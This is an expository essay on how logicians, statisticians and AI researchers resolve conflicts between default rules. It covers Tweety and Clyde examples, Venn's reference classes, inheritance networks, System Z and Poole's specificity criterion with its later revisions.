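# Specificity, reference classes and choosing among conflicting defaults

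## The problem of conflicting defaults and competing reference classes

A default is a rule that normally holds but allows exceptions, such as "birds fly" or "penguins do not fly". Such rules usually cause no difficulty. Someone who hears that Polly is a bird assumes that Polly flies, and drops the assumption on hearing that Polly has a broken wing. But defaults can conflict. In the standard example, Tweety is a penguin and therefore also a bird, so the rule about birds implies that Tweety flies and the rule about penguins implies that Tweety does not. Nothing in either rule determines which should give way.

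Almost everyone picks the penguin rule at once. It is much harder to state the general principle behind that choice, and harder still to say whether the principle holds when the rules are percentages or when neither group is a subgroup of the other. Logicians have studied the problem as part of commonsense reasoning, while philosophers of probability and statisticians study a numerical version called the reference class problem. More recently, it has come up in mathematics, where people try to estimate quantities they cannot calculate.

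### Strict statements and defaults

Not every premise in the Tweety case is a default. "All penguins are birds" has no exceptions, and logicians call such a statement strict. Delgrande and Schaub, in *Compiling Specificity into Approaches to Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, write the example with a double arrow for strict rules and a single arrow for defaults:

- Penguin ⇒ bird
- Bird → flies
- Bird → has wings
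- Penguin → does not fly

A conclusion that rests on a single arrow is defeasible, meaning it is reasonable now but the reasoner may withdraw it after learning more. Straßer (2025) points out in *Nonmonotonic Logic* that doctors making a diagnosis and scientists interpreting an experiment reason this way.

In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, a property called monotony. If "birds fly" means "all birds fly", then adding the premise that some penguin is a bird that can't fly produces a contradiction, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. Non-monotonic logics give up monotony so that new information can remove old conclusions.

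These systems easily resolve conflicts between a default and an established fact. The fact overrides the default, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) explains. For example, if a vet has established that a particular bird cannot fly, we don't apply the default that birds fly. Conflicts between two defaults are harder to resolve, because each default is only a presumption.

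The difficulty appears in default logic, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter proposed in 1980. A typical rule has the form "if x is a bird, and it is consistent with everything else believed that x flies, then conclude that x flies". Suppose the only given fact is that Tweety is a penguin. The strict rule that penguins are birds implies that Tweety is a bird, so the default that birds fly and the default that penguins don't fly can both be applied. If the reasoner applies the bird rule first, it concludes that Tweety flies, and the penguin rule can no longer apply because its conclusion would be inconsistent with that belief. If the reasoner applies the penguin rule first, the bird rule is blocked instead. The result is two complete and internally consistent sets of beliefs, which Reiter called "extensions". Tweety flies in one but not in the other, and plain default logic treats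 them as equally acceptable.

Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, ran into the same problem with a different example. All Québécois are Canadians, and Canadians are typically native English speakers, but Québécois typically are not. They wrote the exception into the general rule, so that a Canadian is presumed to be a native English speaker only if it is consistent to suppose that the person is not Québécois. This works, but as Delgrande and Schaub object, whoever writes the rule has to know the right answer beforehand and put it in by hand. Someone who has added an exception for penguins to the bird rule must change the rule again for emus, and again for kiwis.

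A rule for choosing among conflicting defaults would work from the defaults themselves. It should also set aside only the defaults that are in conflict. Tweety's failure to fly is a reason to set aside "birds fly", but most people would still want to conclude that Tweety has wings, and Delgrande and Schaub require their method to support that conclusion.

### The same problem with numbers

Reiter and Criscuolo warn against confusing "birds fly" with "most birds fly." The first is a default, which describes what a normal bird is like, while the second is a claim about how many birds fly. They note that "most voters prefer Carter" may be true, yet nobody told that Maureen is a voter would assume that she prefers Carter.

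What a majority does support is a probability. If 55% of voters prefer Carter, and nothing else about Maureen bears on the question, then 0.55 is a sensible probability that Maureen prefers Carter. This step from a frequency in a group to a probability for one member of it is called direct inference:

- The frequency of B among the As is r.
- This individual is an A.
- So the probability that this individual is a B is r.

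The group A is the reference class, but every individual belongs to many groups. The English logician John Venn illustrated the problem in the nineteenth century with John Smith, a thirty-year-old man who lives in India and has cancer. In Venn's invented figures, 98 in 100 men aged thirty live another year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. Direct inference therefore gives John Smith a 98%, 90% or 20% chance of surviving the year, depending on which group is the reference class. An insurer aiming only to break even on a one-year policy of £100 could calculate a premium of £2, £10 or £80.

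All three figures can be true together, since each describes a different group of people. They conflict only when someone applies them to one man. This makes the statistical problem a little odder than Tweety's, where "Tweety flies" and "Tweety does not fly" contradict each other outright.

According to Kyburg and Teng's *Evidential Probability* (2001), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach was a strict frequentist, for whom a probability statement describes how often one kind of event occurs in a sequence of others. A single event has no frequency of its own. But people have to make decisions about single events, such as tomorrow's storm or the next roll of a die, so in 1949 Reichenbach allowed statements about them a number too. He called this number a weight and took it from "a suitable reference class". The weight therefore depends on which class counts as suitable. Larger datasets have not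 removed this problem, and *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) counts it among the foundational challenges for data-driven decision-making.

### Three questions about any conflict

Conflicts between rules differ in ways that change what a good answer would be. Three questions bring out most of the differences.

A reasoner can prefer the default for the more specific class only if it knows that one class lies inside the other. It can do this in Tweety's case, since all penguins are birds. In another standard example, Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically are not, and Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. Neither group contains the other, so the classes are incomparable and specificity gives no reason to prefer either default. Reiter and Criscuolo, whose version has a John in place of Nixon, would assume nothing about whether he is a pacifist.

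In intermediate cases, the link between the narrower group and the wider one may itself be a default. University students, for example, are typically but not always adults. Logicians disagree about how much such a link should count when defaults conflict.

Statistics for two incomparable reference classes can leave the frequency in their overlap undetermined. Venn imagined that nine out of ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, that nine out of ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis) benefit from it, and that John Smith is a consumptive Englishman. If 1,000 Englishmen and 1,000 consumptives have gone there, then 100 of the Englishmen improved and 100 of the consumptives got worse. If 100 people belong to both groups, they could be the 100 Englishmen who improved or the 100 consumptives who got worse. The frequency of improvement in John Smith's own group could therefore be anything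 from 0 to 100%. Reichenbach made the general point that reliable figures for a class A and for a class C do not determine the figure for things that are both A and C. According to Kyburg and Teng, the most a logician can then recommend is to collect more data.

When frequencies are estimated from a sample rather than known exactly, a narrower reference class may match the case better but give a less reliable figure. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients who had a certain disease, of whom 800 recovered. Only 10 of them match a new patient in age, sex and medical history, and 5 of those 10 recovered. If we treat the records as random samples, the standard error, a measure of sampling noise, is about 16 percentage points for the narrow group and a little over 1 point for the broad one. The gap between 50% and 80% may therefore reflect a real difference in prognosis, or it may be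 due to chance.

Suppose instead that the hospital knew both frequencies exactly. There would then be little to dispute, because the broad figure is an average over many kinds of patient, including this kind, and adds no information once the exact figure for this kind is known. Much of the statistical dispute over nested classes is therefore about small samples. Defaults such as "birds fly" have no sample sizes, which is one reason the logicians' version of the problem looks tidier.

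An answer can be uncertain because the available facts leave it open, or only because nobody has done the computation. Thinking harder will not reveal whether John Smith survives the year, because the facts in Venn's tables do not settle it. The definition of a prime does settle how many whole numbers x below a million are such that x and x + 1 are both prime, but someone who has not worked it out is still, in a sense, uncertain.

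*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies guesses of this second kind. It starts from the default of treating two quantities as unrelated until an argument shows a relation. For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" are treated as unrelated, multiplying their probabilities gives an estimate of about N/(ln N)² such pairs, or about 5,200 when N is a million. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, and the only even prime is 2, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

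As in the Tweety case, a general presumption gives way to a more particular observation. Here, though, the reasoner learned no new fact about the world and had failed to use information available from the start. The same presumption had also implied, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many such pairs. Christiano and colleagues conclude that probabilities reached in this way account only for chance variation, and not for the possibility that someone will find a relation that overturns the estimate.

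"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) asks whether an algorithm could systematically estimate mathematical quantities from heuristic arguments, which are formal but defeasible pieces of reasoning. Such an algorithm, still hypothetical, is called a heuristic estimator and written G(Y | π). It takes a mathematical expression Y and a set π of heuristic arguments about Y, and returns a best guess of Y's value. In 2022, Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no estimator that met all the conditions they thought reasonable.

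A neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, fix its average output over a given distribution of inputs, but calculating that average exactly is typically intractable. The usual approach is to run a sample of inputs and average the results, which in effect treats the network as a population to survey. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, instead work from the weights, for simple networks whose weights are random, and run no inputs at all. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, their estimates outperformed sampling across a wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The choice of reference class is unusual here because the most specific information about the network is the full calculation, which usually cannot be carried out.

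### Five views

The specificity principle favours the default about the subclass, so Tweety the penguin does not fly. Touretzky, Horty and Thomason's *A Clash of Intuitions* discusses extending this principle to whole chains of defaults, which is called preemption. Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest reference class for which reliable statistics exist. Henry Kyburg thought one rule was not enough, and worked out ordered rules for discarding conflicting statistical statements until only the relevant ones remain. Many statisticians use more than one class, pulling the noisy estimate for a small group towards the average of a larger one. The most recent view, from work on heuristic estimators, is that a more detailed explanation of a neural network's output should override a coarser one.

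## The view that the more specific default wins

The specificity principle is easy to apply to Tweety, where only two rules compete and one class plainly lies inside the other. But a large store of general knowledge contains long chains of defaults, and a program has to work out from them which class is more specific. Artificial intelligence researchers ran into this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when they began to store such knowledge as networks of classes.

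### Inheritance networks

An inheritance network is a diagram of nodes joined by arrows, called links. A node stands for an individual, such as Clyde, or for a class, such as elephants or grey things. A positive link x → y means that x's are normally y's, and a negative link x ↛ y means that x's are normally not y's. Some networks also contain strict links, which allow no exceptions. Most networks have no loops. If penguins were normally birds and birds were normally penguins, the links would form a loop and neither class would be more specific than the other.

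A path represents an argument as a chain of links that all point the same way. For example, Tweety → penguin → bird → flies is the argument that Tweety flies because Tweety is a penguin, penguins are birds and birds fly. In *Defeasible inheritance systems and reactive diagrams*, Gabbay and Schlechta (2008) allow a path at most one negative link, which must come last. We cannot infer whether penguins appear on radar from "penguins do not fly" and "flying things appear on radar", so we cannot extend an argument past a link that says what something is not.

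Without conflicts, a reasoner can accept the conclusion of every path. When two paths from the same node support opposite conclusions, it needs a way to choose, and most early programs chose the shorter path. The standard counterexample is an elephant called Clyde:

- Clyde → royal elephant
- Royal elephant → elephant
- Elephant → grey
- Royal elephant ↛ grey

The path to "not grey" has two links and the path to "grey" has three, so the shortest-path rule gives the right answer. The link Clyde → elephant is true but redundant, since the network already implies it. Adding it, however, creates a second path to "grey", Clyde → elephant → grey, which also has two links. As Touretzky and colleagues explain, a shortest-path program faced with a tie will either pick a side arbitrarily or report that both conclusions are true. If Clyde's link to "royal elephant" ran through one more class, such as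 the royal elephants of Siam, the new path to "grey" would be the shorter one and the program would wrongly conclude that Clyde is grey.

The length of a path depends on how many intermediate classes someone happened to write down, not on facts about elephants. Adding the shortest-path rule's own conclusions to the network as new links can also change its conclusions, so the rule is not stable in the sense Vogel and Popowich define in *A Parametric Definition for a Family of Inheritance Reasoners*.

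### Inferential distance

David Touretzky's repair replaced link counting with an ordering he called inferential distance. Under this ordering, Clyde is nearer to class B than to class C if a path runs from Clyde through B to C. One path runs from Clyde through "royal elephant" to "elephant", so Clyde is nearer to "royal elephant". The redundant link does not remove that path, so it does not change the ordering. When no such path exists in either direction, as is the case for many pairs of classes, inferential distance gives no preference.

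Gabbay and Schlechta set out one version of the method as a procedure. To find out whether x is a y:

1. If a direct link runs from x to y, accept it.
2. Otherwise, list every class that has a direct link to y, positive or negative.
3. Cross out the classes that x cannot reach by an accepted positive path.
4. Among the classes left, cross out any class that another of them can reach by an accepted positive path, if their links to y disagree.
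5. If the remaining links to y agree, accept their conclusion. If they disagree, draw no conclusion.

Steps 3 and 4 use earlier answers about other paths, so the procedure starts with the simplest questions and moves on to more complex ones. Because the network has no loops, no answer depends on itself.

The classes with a direct link to "grey" are "elephant" and "royal elephant", and Clyde can reach both. "Royal elephant" can reach "elephant" and their links to "grey" conflict, so step 4 removes "elephant". Only the negative link from "royal elephant" remains, so Clyde is not grey. Adding a direct link from Clyde to "elephant" doesn't change the result, because Clyde could already reach "elephant".

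### On-path and off-path preemption

The argument through "royal elephant" preempts the one that relies on elephants in general. Two accounts of when this happens disagree if Clyde is also an African elephant. Suppose the network links Clyde to "African elephant" and "African elephant" to "elephant", but has no direct link between "African elephant" and "grey". A new path then runs from Clyde to "grey" through "African elephant" and "elephant".

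Touretzky's original system used on-path preemption, in which a more specific class can defeat a path only if the class lies on that path or the path is a shortened version of one that contains the class. "Royal elephant" defeats Clyde → elephant → grey, because that path skips a step of Clyde → royal elephant → elephant → grey. The path through "African elephant" is not a shortened version of any path that contains "royal elephant", so it is not defeated, and the system leaves Clyde's colour undecided.

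Erik Sandewall argued in 1986 that this is too strict. African elephants have no colour rule of their own and are grey only because elephants are, so the rule about royal elephants should override the rule about elephants, whichever route Clyde inherits greyness by. This approach, called off-path preemption, requires only a path from Clyde to "royal elephant" and a path from "royal elephant" to "elephant". The five-step procedure uses off-path preemption and yields the conclusion that Clyde is not grey.

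Most people probably agree with Sandewall about Clyde, but Touretzky and colleagues gave the same network different labels. George is a marine and a chaplain. Marines and chaplains are normally men, men normally drink beer, and chaplains normally do not. Off-path preemption implies that George does not drink beer, but this seems much less certain than the conclusion about Clyde, because marines may drink much more than other men. Vogel and Popowich cite a reply by Al-Asady and Narayanan, who point out that the argument for George's drinking beer relies only on his being a man, which is more general information than his being a chaplain.

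The reply is correct about the network as drawn. The doubt about George comes from something most readers believe about marines that the network leaves out. If we add a direct link from "marine" to "drinks beer", off-path preemption no longer reaches a conclusion, because neither marines nor chaplains are the more specific class. So the disagreement is largely about what a missing link means. Off-path preemption treats it as evidence that marines are like other men when it comes to drinking beer, whereas on-path preemption leaves open the possibility that nobody has recorded a difference. Off-path preemption therefore suits a network whose builders added a link wherever a class was unusual, and few large networks are likely to be that complete.

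### Further choices and problems

*A Clash of Intuitions* describes four choices, one of which is between on-path and off-path preemption. Another is whether a reasoner should draw no conclusion when a conflict is unresolved or develop each side separately. A third is what counts as consistent. In classical logic, "elephants are grey" and "elephants are not grey" can both be true if there are no elephants, but they are inconsistent in Touretzky's system because the typical elephant cannot be both.

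The remaining choice is the direction of reasoning. In a downward system, properties pass from a class to its subclasses and members, so an individual can inherit only what the class just above it has. In an upward system, arguments start from the individual and extend one link at a time. *On Principles and Problems of Defeasible Inheritance* (Schlechta and Makinson 1992) presents a simple diagram in which the downward approach conflicts with specificity. The diagram uses only letters, which we replace here with elephants. Members of the king's herd are elephants, and are normally royal elephants, so they are normally not grey. Clara belongs to the herd but is not a royal elephant, so she should be grey like any other elephant. Upward reasoning gives this answer. In a downward system, the herd does not inherit greyness, so Clara cannot inherit it from the herd and her colour stays undecided.

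In another of their diagrams, a wrong argument supports a correct conclusion. Suppose birds fly, penguins do not, and penguins with jetpacks do. Tweety is a penguin with a jetpack, so Tweety flies. The jetpack rule supports this conclusion, since the penguin rule has already defeated the bird rule. But a definition Horty, Thomason and Touretzky published in 1987 also accepts the path from Tweety through "bird" to "flies".

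The problem appears when we add that flying things normally appear on radar and birds normally do not. Under the 1987 definition, the path through "bird" makes "bird" more specific than "flying thing", so we conclude that Tweety does not appear on radar. Schlechta and Makinson object that being a bird is not why Tweety flies, so neither class is more specific in Tweety's case and the reasoner should draw no conclusion. The five-step procedure gives the answer they criticise because it uses the general link from birds to flying without checking that it holds for Tweety.

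Other diagrams cause trouble because one conflict depends on another. In the "double diamond", a reasoner leaves the first conflict unsettled and, as a result, accepts one side of the second. Some conclusions also hold however a conflict is resolved, even though no single argument establishes them. Vogel and Popowich repeat an example from Stein, in which conflicting defaults leave open whether a seedless grape vine is a fruit plant or an arbor plant. It is a plant either way, but a method that requires a single accepted path for each conclusion will miss this. David Poole had already proposed in 1985 to compare the specificity of whole arguments instead of tracing individual links.

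### The probabilistic case for specificity

All these systems assume that more specific information deserves priority. Probability theory offers a reason, provided we read "birds fly" as the claim that the probability of flying, given that something is a bird, is close to 1. The derivation starts from the definition of conditional probability:

P(flies | penguin and bird) = P(flies and penguin and bird) / P(penguin and bird)

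If all penguins are birds, then "penguin and bird" picks out exactly the same animals as "penguin". We can therefore drop "bird" from the top and bottom of the fraction:

P(flies | penguin and bird) = P(flies and penguin) / P(penguin) = P(flies | penguin)

The proportion of birds that fly does not affect the result. Someone who knows that Tweety is a penguin learns nothing more on hearing that Tweety is a bird, so there is no second piece of evidence to weigh.

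Reading "birds fly" as a probability risks confusing defaults with statistics, which Reiter and Criscuolo warn against. Eklund's *Research developments in multiple inheritance with exceptions* (1994) gives the example of "Penguin Island", where P(flies | bird) is low because most of the birds are penguins. But the argument for specificity still holds, since the derivation works whatever proportion of birds fly.

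The derivation requires a strict link between the classes. Suppose adults are normally employed, students are normally not employed, and students are normally adults. Of 100 students, 60 are adults, and 36 of those adults have jobs. None of the younger students does. Both defaults about students hold for a majority, since 64 of the 100 have no job and 60 are adults. Sam is a student and an adult. Specificity implies that Sam is not employed, but 60% of adult students are. Adult students can have a different employment rate from students as a whole because not all students are adults.

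How badly the step can fail depends on how strong the defaults are. Employed adult students cannot outnumber employed students, so:

P(employed | student and adult) ≤ P(employed | student) / P(adult | student)

In Sam's case the limit is 0.36/0.60, or 60%, the figure we found. If 95 of the 100 students were adults and only 5 students had jobs, the limit would be 5/95, or about 5%. So when "normally" means "nearly always", the specificity principle remains almost fully reliable when the link is a default, but when it means "more often than not", the principle can give the wrong answer.

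The right choice is less clear when the individual is an exception to the link that makes one class more specific than the other. Suppose students count as more specific than adults only because students normally live away from home, and people who live away from home are normally adults. Sam is a student and an adult but lives with his parents. Gabbay and Schlechta would still prefer the rule about students, because they treat the comparison between the two classes as fixed for every individual. Schlechta and Makinson give an opposing argument, that Sam may belong to an unusual part of the class of students where the comparison no longer holds. The example with 100 students gives this argument some support, since the problem there also came from a part of the class that differed from the whole.

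### Green birds and penguins' wings

The derivation also assumes that we know nothing relevant about Tweety except that it is a penguin and a bird. In practice we always know more. If a bird is green, "green bird" is a more specific class than "bird", and a high P(flies | bird) puts almost no limit on P(flies | green bird). Green birds might be so rare that P(flies | bird) would hardly change if none of them could fly.

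Delgrande and Schaub describe the same difficulty in conditional logics, in which "birds fly" means "in the most normal situations where something is a bird, it flies". These logics handle Tweety correctly without an added rule about specificity. But they do not imply that a green bird flies, because being green might matter. A reasoner must also assume that a detail is irrelevant unless something indicates otherwise.

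System Z, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed in 1990, provides such an assumption by ranking the defaults. A rule goes into the lowest rank if some possible case satisfies its condition and conclusion without violating any other rule. "Birds fly" and "birds have wings" pass this test, because an ordinary bird that has wings and flies violates nothing. "Penguins do not fly" fails, because a flightless penguin that is a bird violates "birds fly", so it goes into the next rank, together with "penguins are birds". System Z then assumes that things are as normal as the known facts allow, and it measures how abnormal a case is by the highest-ranked rule the case violates. A green bird that flies violates nothing, so green birds fly.

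However, System Z does not support the conclusion that penguins have wings. A flightless penguin already violates one low-ranked rule, and lacking wings would violate another of the same rank. Only the highest rank among the violated rules counts, so penguins with wings and penguins without them are equally normal. The ranking can also compare unrelated rules. When Delgrande and Schaub add "large animals are calm" to the example, System Z implies that large animals are normally not penguins.

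They solve this by using Pearl's test only to find conflicts and leaving an ordinary system, such as default logic, to draw conclusions. They look for the smallest sets of rules that contain a conflict between a more specific and a less specific rule. The only such set in this example is "birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly". Removing any of the three removes the conflict or the difference in specificity. They then make the less specific rule give way by rewriting it as "if x is a bird, and it is consistent to suppose that x flies and is not a penguin, conclude that x flies".

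Reiter and Criscuolo wrote a similar exception by hand, but this method derives it from the defaults. If someone adds a rule that emus do not fly, the method finds the new conflict and adds emus to the exception. "Birds have wings" is not in any conflicting set, so the method leaves it unchanged and penguins have wings. Green birds fly, because default logic applies a rule unless something blocks it.

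The method can require a lot of computation, since the number of conflicting sets can grow exponentially with the number of rules. It also assumes that an exception in one respect is no evidence of an exception in another. This assumption gives the right result for penguins, which have wings even though they cannot fly. But if the network contained "birds have strong flight muscles", the method would yield the false conclusion that emus have them too. Someone would have to add that exception as a separate rule, although the reason for it is closely connected with the reason emus cannot fly.

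### Experiments on people and language models

The accepted answers to these puzzles come from specialists, and other people often answer differently. Elio and Pelletier (1996), in *On Reasoning with Default Rules and Exceptions*, gave 69 people problems with a default and one known exception, such as a medical journal that is not in the usual library. Specialists say the exception should not affect conclusions about the next journal. When the problem did not compare the two items, 70% of responses applied the default, but 45% did when the items shared features that might explain the exception.

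In a second experiment, 64 people read about nested classes, such as conifers with bitter sap and a subclass with sweet sap. When asked about another member of the subclass, with "can't tell" as an option, about 70% followed the narrower rule for natural kinds and about 57% for artificial ones. In tests that Vogel and Popowich describe, people rarely reasoned as preemption predicts, and they tended to call complicated networks undecided.

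Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models from the period of GPT-4 and Claude 3 on 20 patterns of default reasoning. Each pattern had 20 yes-or-no questions, plus matching questions with invented words. Fifteen of the patterns have uncontroversial answers. These include the penguin case but not its variant with a default link. On these 15, seven models scored above 90%, and the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored 96.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Among models that scored above 75%, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points on average. A common error in the written reasoning was treating a default as a rule without exceptions.

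## Comparing whole arguments by their specificity

In an inheritance network, each default has a single condition, such as being a penguin, but many ordinary rules have several. Prakken (1991), in *A tool in modelling disagreement in law*, gives the example of a borrower who must normally repay a loan, but not if someone else has already repaid it. The exception has two conditions, that the person took out a loan and that someone else has repaid it. We could add a class for borrowers whose loans someone else has repaid, but then we would need a new class for every combination of conditions that might matter.

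A rule with more conditions is not always more specific, either. Suppose one default is that penguins swim well, and another is that penguins that are birds do not. The second has an extra condition, but every penguin is a bird, so it is no more specific. *Computing Generalized Specificity* (Stolzenburg, García and colleagues, 2003) uses an example of this form to show that comparing two rules in isolation can mislead. Whether one rule is more specific than another depends on the other rules, and an argument may chain several rules together.

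### Poole's criterion

Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, compares whole arguments by the situations in which they would apply. An argument here is a set D of defaults, applied to particular individuals, together with the conclusion g that they support. Poole keeps the strict rules, such as "all penguins are birds", but sets aside the facts of the case, such as "Tweety is a penguin". He considers what each argument would support if the known facts were different.

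A set of possible facts H activates an argument if H, the strict rules N and the defaults D together imply g. One argument is at least as specific as its rival if every set that activates it also activates the rival. Sets that settle the conclusion without any help from the defaults do not count. In symbols, where ∪ combines sets, ⊢ means "implies" and ⊬ means "does not imply", (D₁, g₁) is at least as specific as (D₂, g₂) if, for every H:

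if N ∪ H ∪ D₁ ⊢ g₁ and N ∪ H ⊬ g₁, then N ∪ H ∪ D₂ ⊢ g₂

The argument is strictly more specific if this holds but the same condition with the two arguments swapped does not. (This is the version in most later papers. In Poole's own version, the middle condition is that N ∪ H ∪ D₂ does not imply g₁.)

In Tweety's case, D₁ contains "if Tweety is a penguin, Tweety does not fly" and D₂ contains "if Tweety is a bird, Tweety flies". Three possible facts matter:

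- "Tweety is a penguin" activates both arguments, because all penguins are birds.
- "Tweety is a bird" activates only the argument that Tweety flies.
- "Tweety does not fly" settles the conclusion of the penguin argument outright, so it does not count.

Every set that counts for the penguin argument also activates the bird argument, but not the other way round, so the penguin argument is strictly more specific. Without the exclusion, "Tweety does not fly" would activate the penguin argument but not the bird argument, and neither argument would be more specific than the other.

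In Poole's chained example, we know only that Fred is a university student, and we apply the earlier defaults about students, adults and employment. The argument that Fred has a job runs from "student" through "adult" to "employed", and the argument that he does not runs directly from "student" to "not employed". "Fred is a student" activates both arguments, while "Fred is an adult" activates only the argument that he has a job, so the argument that he does not is strictly more specific. This result does not depend on the number of steps, so adding redundant links does not change it. For Nixon, "Republican" activates one argument and "Quaker" activates the other, so neither argument is more specific.

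Poole also found a case where the criterion gives an answer he called "seemingly unintuitive". His version uses letters, but we can restate it with Fred and his flatmate Mary, who is also a student. Their household qualifies for a benefit if neither has a job, and does not qualify if both do. For each of them, the more specific argument concludes that they have no job, so the argument that the household qualifies should win. But consider the possible facts "Fred is a student" and "Mary has no job". Together they activate the argument that the household qualifies, but not its rival, which needs Mary to have a job. So neither combined argument counts as more specific, even though each part of one is more specific than the matching part of the other.

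### Arguments and counterarguments

Comparing only final conclusions can also hide a bad step in the middle of an argument. In a simplified version of Prakken's counterexample, Tweety is a penguin. Birds normally fly, but penguins normally do not. Birds are normally not famous, but flying penguins normally are famous. Someone could argue that Tweety flies because it is a bird, and is famous because it is a flying penguin. By Poole's criterion, this argument is more specific than "Tweety is a bird, so Tweety is not famous", since it applies only to penguins. But it relies on Tweety flying, which the penguin rule defeats. Poole recognised that every intermediate conclusion must also be acceptable, but his comparison of two arguments does not check this.

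*A mathematical treatment of defeasible reasoning and its implementation* (Simari and Loui, 1992) combines Poole's criterion with the philosopher John Pollock's theory of warrant, which concerns the arguments that survive their counterarguments. Stolzenburg and colleagues describe how this works in Defeasible Logic Programming, a language that builds on Simari and Loui's system. A counterargument can attack any intermediate conclusion, and it succeeds if it is more specific than the part it attacks or if neither is more specific. "Penguins do not fly" therefore defeats the argument for Tweety's fame by attacking the intermediate conclusion that Tweety flies. The counterargument may itself face counterarguments, so the program builds a tree of attacks and replies before it accepts a conclusion.

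Comparing whole arguments takes more work than a single comparison because the program has to search for attacks on every step and then for attacks on those attacks. Loui, Norman and colleagues (1992) found in *Computing Specificity* that a reasonably efficient program required correcting one of Simari and Loui's results for shortening the search, which meant revising Poole's concept of specificity.

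The replies can also reinstate the wrong argument, as the earlier jetpack example shows. Once the jetpack rule defeats the penguin rule, the argument that Tweety flies because birds fly has no undefeated attacker, so the program accepts it again. *Rethinking specificity in defeasible reasoning and its effect in argument reinstatement* (Bodanza and Alessio, 2017) identifies this general problem and shows that it affects Defeasible Logic Programming.

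Prakken's other objection is that Poole's defaults can also be applied backwards, because they are ordinary "if … then" statements. Suppose Bob has killed an attacker. Killers are normally guilty, killers who act in self-defence are normally not, and people who defend themselves against an attack normally act in self-defence. From the two rules about guilt, we can infer that Bob did not act in self-defence, because otherwise he would be both guilty and not guilty. No lawyer would argue this way, and it creates a dispute over self-defence where there is none. Prakken avoids it by using Reiter's default logic, whose rules, like those in Defeasible Logic Programming, can be applied only from condition to conclusion.

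### Making the comparison computable

Poole's criterion covers every set of possible facts. With n possible facts there are 2ⁿ sets, so 30 facts give more than a billion. Stolzenburg and colleagues wanted a method that considers only the relevant sets.

Their method works backwards from the conclusion, replacing each statement with the conditions of a rule that implies it. The resulting sets, called activation sets, count once the method has used at least one default. In one example, players normally kick the ball, sweepers (a type of defender) normally do not, and eager sweepers normally do. All sweepers are players, and Diego is an eager sweeper.

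| Argument | Activation sets that count |
|---|---|
| Diego is a player, so he kicks | {player}, {sweeper} |
| Diego is a sweeper, so he does not kick | {sweeper} |
| Diego is an eager sweeper, so he kicks | {sweeper, eager} |

The program then checks whether each activation set for one argument also activates the other. The argument about eager sweepers is more specific than the one about sweepers, which is more specific than the one about players. *Defeasible Logic Programming* counts an argument as more specific if it is more precise, like the one that uses Diego's eagerness, or more direct, like the one that goes straight from "sweeper" to "does not kick".

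However, looking only at the rules in the two arguments does not always reproduce Poole's criterion. Stolzenburg and colleagues give a counterexample in letters, which we can restate as a question about whether Ann will go to a party. Her car is outside, it is a holiday, and she has an invitation. The rules are:

- If Ann's car is outside, she is normally in town.
- On holidays, Ann is normally free.
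- If she is in town and free, she normally does not go to parties.
- If she is in town, free and has an invitation, she normally goes.
- On holidays, Ann normally works as the DJ.
- If she is in town and working as the DJ, she always goes.

By Poole's criterion, the argument from the invitation is not more specific than the opposing argument, even though it uses everything in that argument and one more fact. Take the possible facts "Ann's car is outside" and "Ann is working as the DJ". Together with the default about her car, they imply that she goes. They do not imply that she is free, so they do not activate the opposing argument. "Ann is working as the DJ" is a possible fact only because of a default that neither argument uses.

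Stolzenburg and colleagues therefore offer two versions. The first matches the original criterion exactly but takes a lot of computation, because it has to examine rules outside the two arguments. The second, which they used in their software, takes less computation because it ignores those rules, but it departs from the original criterion. It favours the invitation argument, as most people probably would. When every rule has only one condition and there are no strict rules, the comparison is quick because each argument is a single chain.

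### Wirth and Stolzenburg's amendment

Poole's relation "more specific than" is not transitive, although we would expect it to be. One argument can be more specific than a second, and the second more specific than a third, without the first being more specific than the third. Wirth and Stolzenburg (2013) proved this in *David Poole's Specificity Revised*. They also proved that Simari and Loui's closely related relation is not transitive, although Simari and Loui had stated as a lemma that it was.

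The following medical example has the same structure as their counterexample. A patient has a fever, a cough and a rash:

- Patients with a fever should normally rest.
- Patients with a fever and a cough should normally see a doctor.
- Patients with a fever, a cough and a rash normally have measles.
- Patients with measles should normally isolate.
- Patients with measles must always see a doctor.

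The argument for isolating is more specific than the argument for seeing a doctor. It can start from all three symptoms or from measles, and either implies that the patient should see a doctor. The argument for seeing a doctor is more specific than the argument for resting, because it needs a cough as well as a fever. Measles does not count in this comparison, since it implies that the patient must see a doctor. But the argument for isolating is not more specific than the argument for resting. "The patient has measles" activates the argument for isolating without activating the argument for resting, because no rule implies that measles patients have a fever. Specificity is therefore not transitive, because the possible fact "measles" counts in some comparisons and not in others.

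Wirth and Stolzenburg's amendment allows only possible facts that follow from the actual facts by strict rules. This includes the patient's symptoms but excludes measles, which is only a default conclusion. Arguments whose conclusions follow by strict rules alone rank above all others. For the rest, one argument is at least as specific as another if every allowed set of facts that activates the first also activates the second. This relation is transitive and favours Ann's invitation argument without using outside rules.

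The main drawback is that Fred's case becomes a tie. The only fact is that he is a student, which activates both arguments. "Fred is an adult" would separate them, but the amendment rules it out because it is only a default conclusion. Wirth and Stolzenburg (2014) report in *A Series of Revisions of David Poole's Specificity* that this change is the main obstacle to getting their relation accepted. They reply that adding an intermediate step, such as "adult", should not by itself make an argument less specific.

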